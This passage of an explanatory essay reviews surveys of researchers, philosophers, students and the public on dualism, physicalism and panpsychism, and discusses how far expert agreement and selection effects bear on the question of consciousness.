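Researchers are more confident about their field's progress than about its results. In Michel's survey, 78% said the science of consciousness had made progress, although 34% thought it less rigorous than other fields and only 8% thought it more rigorous. When Francken's group asked for the most likely neural signs of conscious vision, the most popular choice, measures of integration and complexity, got 46 mentions, compared with 42 for "don't know".

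### Students, health workers and the public

*Dualism Persists in the Science of Mind* (Demertzi, Liew and colleagues, 2009) reports two older surveys in which 250 students in Edinburgh and 1,858 people at public or scientific meetings on consciousness responded to four statements. A team in Liège ran the larger survey, and many of its respondents were health workers.

| | Edinburgh students | Everyone in the Liège survey | Medical professionals | Nurses, psychologists and similar |
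|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that mind and brain are two separate things | 67% | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Denied that the mind is fundamentally physical | 64% | Probably 59% | 55% | 64% |
| Agreed that some spiritual part of us survives death | 70% | 40% | 38% | 38% |
| Agreed that each of us has a soul separate from the body | 65% | 40% | 36% | 44% |

The 59% figure is a correction. Demertzi and colleagues write in one place that 41% of the Liège group denied that the mind is physical, but elsewhere that a majority did. The figures for health workers are also consistent with a majority denying it, so 41% is probably the share who *agreed* that it is physical.

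The students were young, and 36 of the 250 were studying divinity, so they may not be typical even of students. The people in Liège had chosen to attend a meeting on consciousness.

People can reject the soul without accepting physicalism. Of the medical professionals, 425 denied that the mind is fundamentally physical, but only 272 believed in a separate soul. Even allowing for people who skipped a question, more than a hundred must have denied that the mind is physical without believing in a soul. Some of them may have held a view like Chalmers's. Others may have thought of the mind as something like software, which a functionalist could call different from the brain without believing in anything supernatural.

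In the Liège survey, religious people had about eight times the odds of believing that something of us survives death and more than five times the odds of believing in a soul, but only 1.8 times the odds of saying that mind and brain are separate.

More recent research suggests that a single label rarely fits people's views. In 2025 Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano, in *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, asked members of the public the same questions about consciousness and about digestion. The comparison was useful because someone who resists any talk of physical processes would resist it for digestion too. People generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and those with a stronger belief in an immortal soul were more likely to call consciousness non-physical.

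Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian found in *Neurodualism* (2021) that people also tend to assume the brain affects the mind more than the mind affects the brain. This is an odd sort of dualism, since a follower of Descartes would expect each to affect the other substantially. In an article that Stephen Downes discusses on his website, Jussi Valtonen proposes that people combine parts of dualism and its opposite into their own theory. Downes thinks people may just be inconsistent.

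### Panpsychists who doubt that particles are conscious

Even professional philosophers can give answers that seem inconsistent. In the 2020 survey, 7.5% accepted or leaned towards panpsychism, but when Bourget and Chalmers asked which things are conscious, only 2% included particles. In his 2021 blog post *materialism remains the majority view but only just*, Goff suspects that people answered the particle question by thinking of the evidence on neural correlates, and the panpsychism question by thinking of the best solution to the hard problem.

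If he is right, some philosophers start from the brain when asked which things are conscious but turn to metaphysics when asked why anything is conscious. Others may believe that consciousness is made of something simpler that particles have.

Wording may also explain some of the disagreement about machines. About 67% of Francken's researchers thought machines are or could be conscious, while 39% of philosophers said some future AI systems will be conscious and 27% rejected this. Someone who thinks a conscious machine is possible may doubt that anyone will build one. Both groups answered before chatbots became popular, so their opinions may have changed.

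### What agreement among experts is worth

Suppose that each philosopher is slightly better than a coin at choosing between physicalism and non-physicalism, and is right 55% of the time. Suppose also that they all make up their minds independently. In the 2020 survey, 900 chose physicalism and 556 chose non-physicalism, a difference of 344. If we started with even odds, the odds in favour of physicalism would now be

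(0.55 / 0.45)³⁴⁴ ≈ 10³⁰ to 1.

A survey doesn't justify that much confidence. Philosophers read the same books and learn from one another, so their opinions are far from independent. We also don't know that they are right more often than chance, because nobody has been able to check their answers about consciousness. If they were right only 45% of the time, the same vote would be equally strong evidence for non-physicalism.

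People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. Suppose half of 1,000 students are physicalists, and 30% of the physicalists and 10% of the others become consciousness researchers. The field will then have 150 physicalists and 50 non-physicalists. A survey would find that 75% of the experts were physicalists, even if studying consciousness had changed nobody's mind.

A similar selection effect may occur in the philosophy of religion, where about 78% of specialists believe in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few atheists would take this as strong evidence for God, because believers are more likely to choose the subject. Physicalists who discount the 78% for this reason should be equally careful about citing neuroscientists' views in support of physicalism.

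The people who answer a survey are also not a random sample. Bourget and Chalmers found that specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented. Adjusting for specialism and gender lowered support for physicalism by about two percentage points and for dualism by about three, but they couldn't adjust for other reasons why 77% of the people they invited didn't finish the survey. Francken's group reached about 37% of the people at the 2018 conference and 16% in 2019, and people who think a science of consciousness is impossible had little reason to attend.

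Agreement among informed people is still some evidence. Philosophers of mind know the arguments about zombies and Mary well, and many have spent years looking for mistakes in them. We would expect most of these specialists to reject physicalism if the arguments clearly worked, and hardly any to reject it if the arguments were obviously confused. Among those who chose a side, about two-thirds are physicalists. This suggests that the arguments are neither decisive nor silly, and gives someone who can't assess them a reason not to be very sure of either view.

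An opinion also counts for more when it is the opposite of what we would expect from how the group was selected. Two-thirds of Francken's respondents said that an account of functions and behaviour would leave something out, although we would expect a conference on the science of consciousness to attract people who think science can explain it. Their answer is a better reason to take the explanatory gap seriously than the same answer from a group of dualists, but the ambiguous wording weakens it.

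Francken and colleagues say their survey results will not serve as evidence in the science of consciousness. They are right that a vote can't replace an experiment such as Cogitate. But most people will never read the experiments, and a fair survey is a better guide for them than whichever expert they happen to hear.

None of these surveys included a question about what researchers should study first, so none directly measured support for the brain-first approach as a research policy. The answers about physicalism are only a rough guide to that support.
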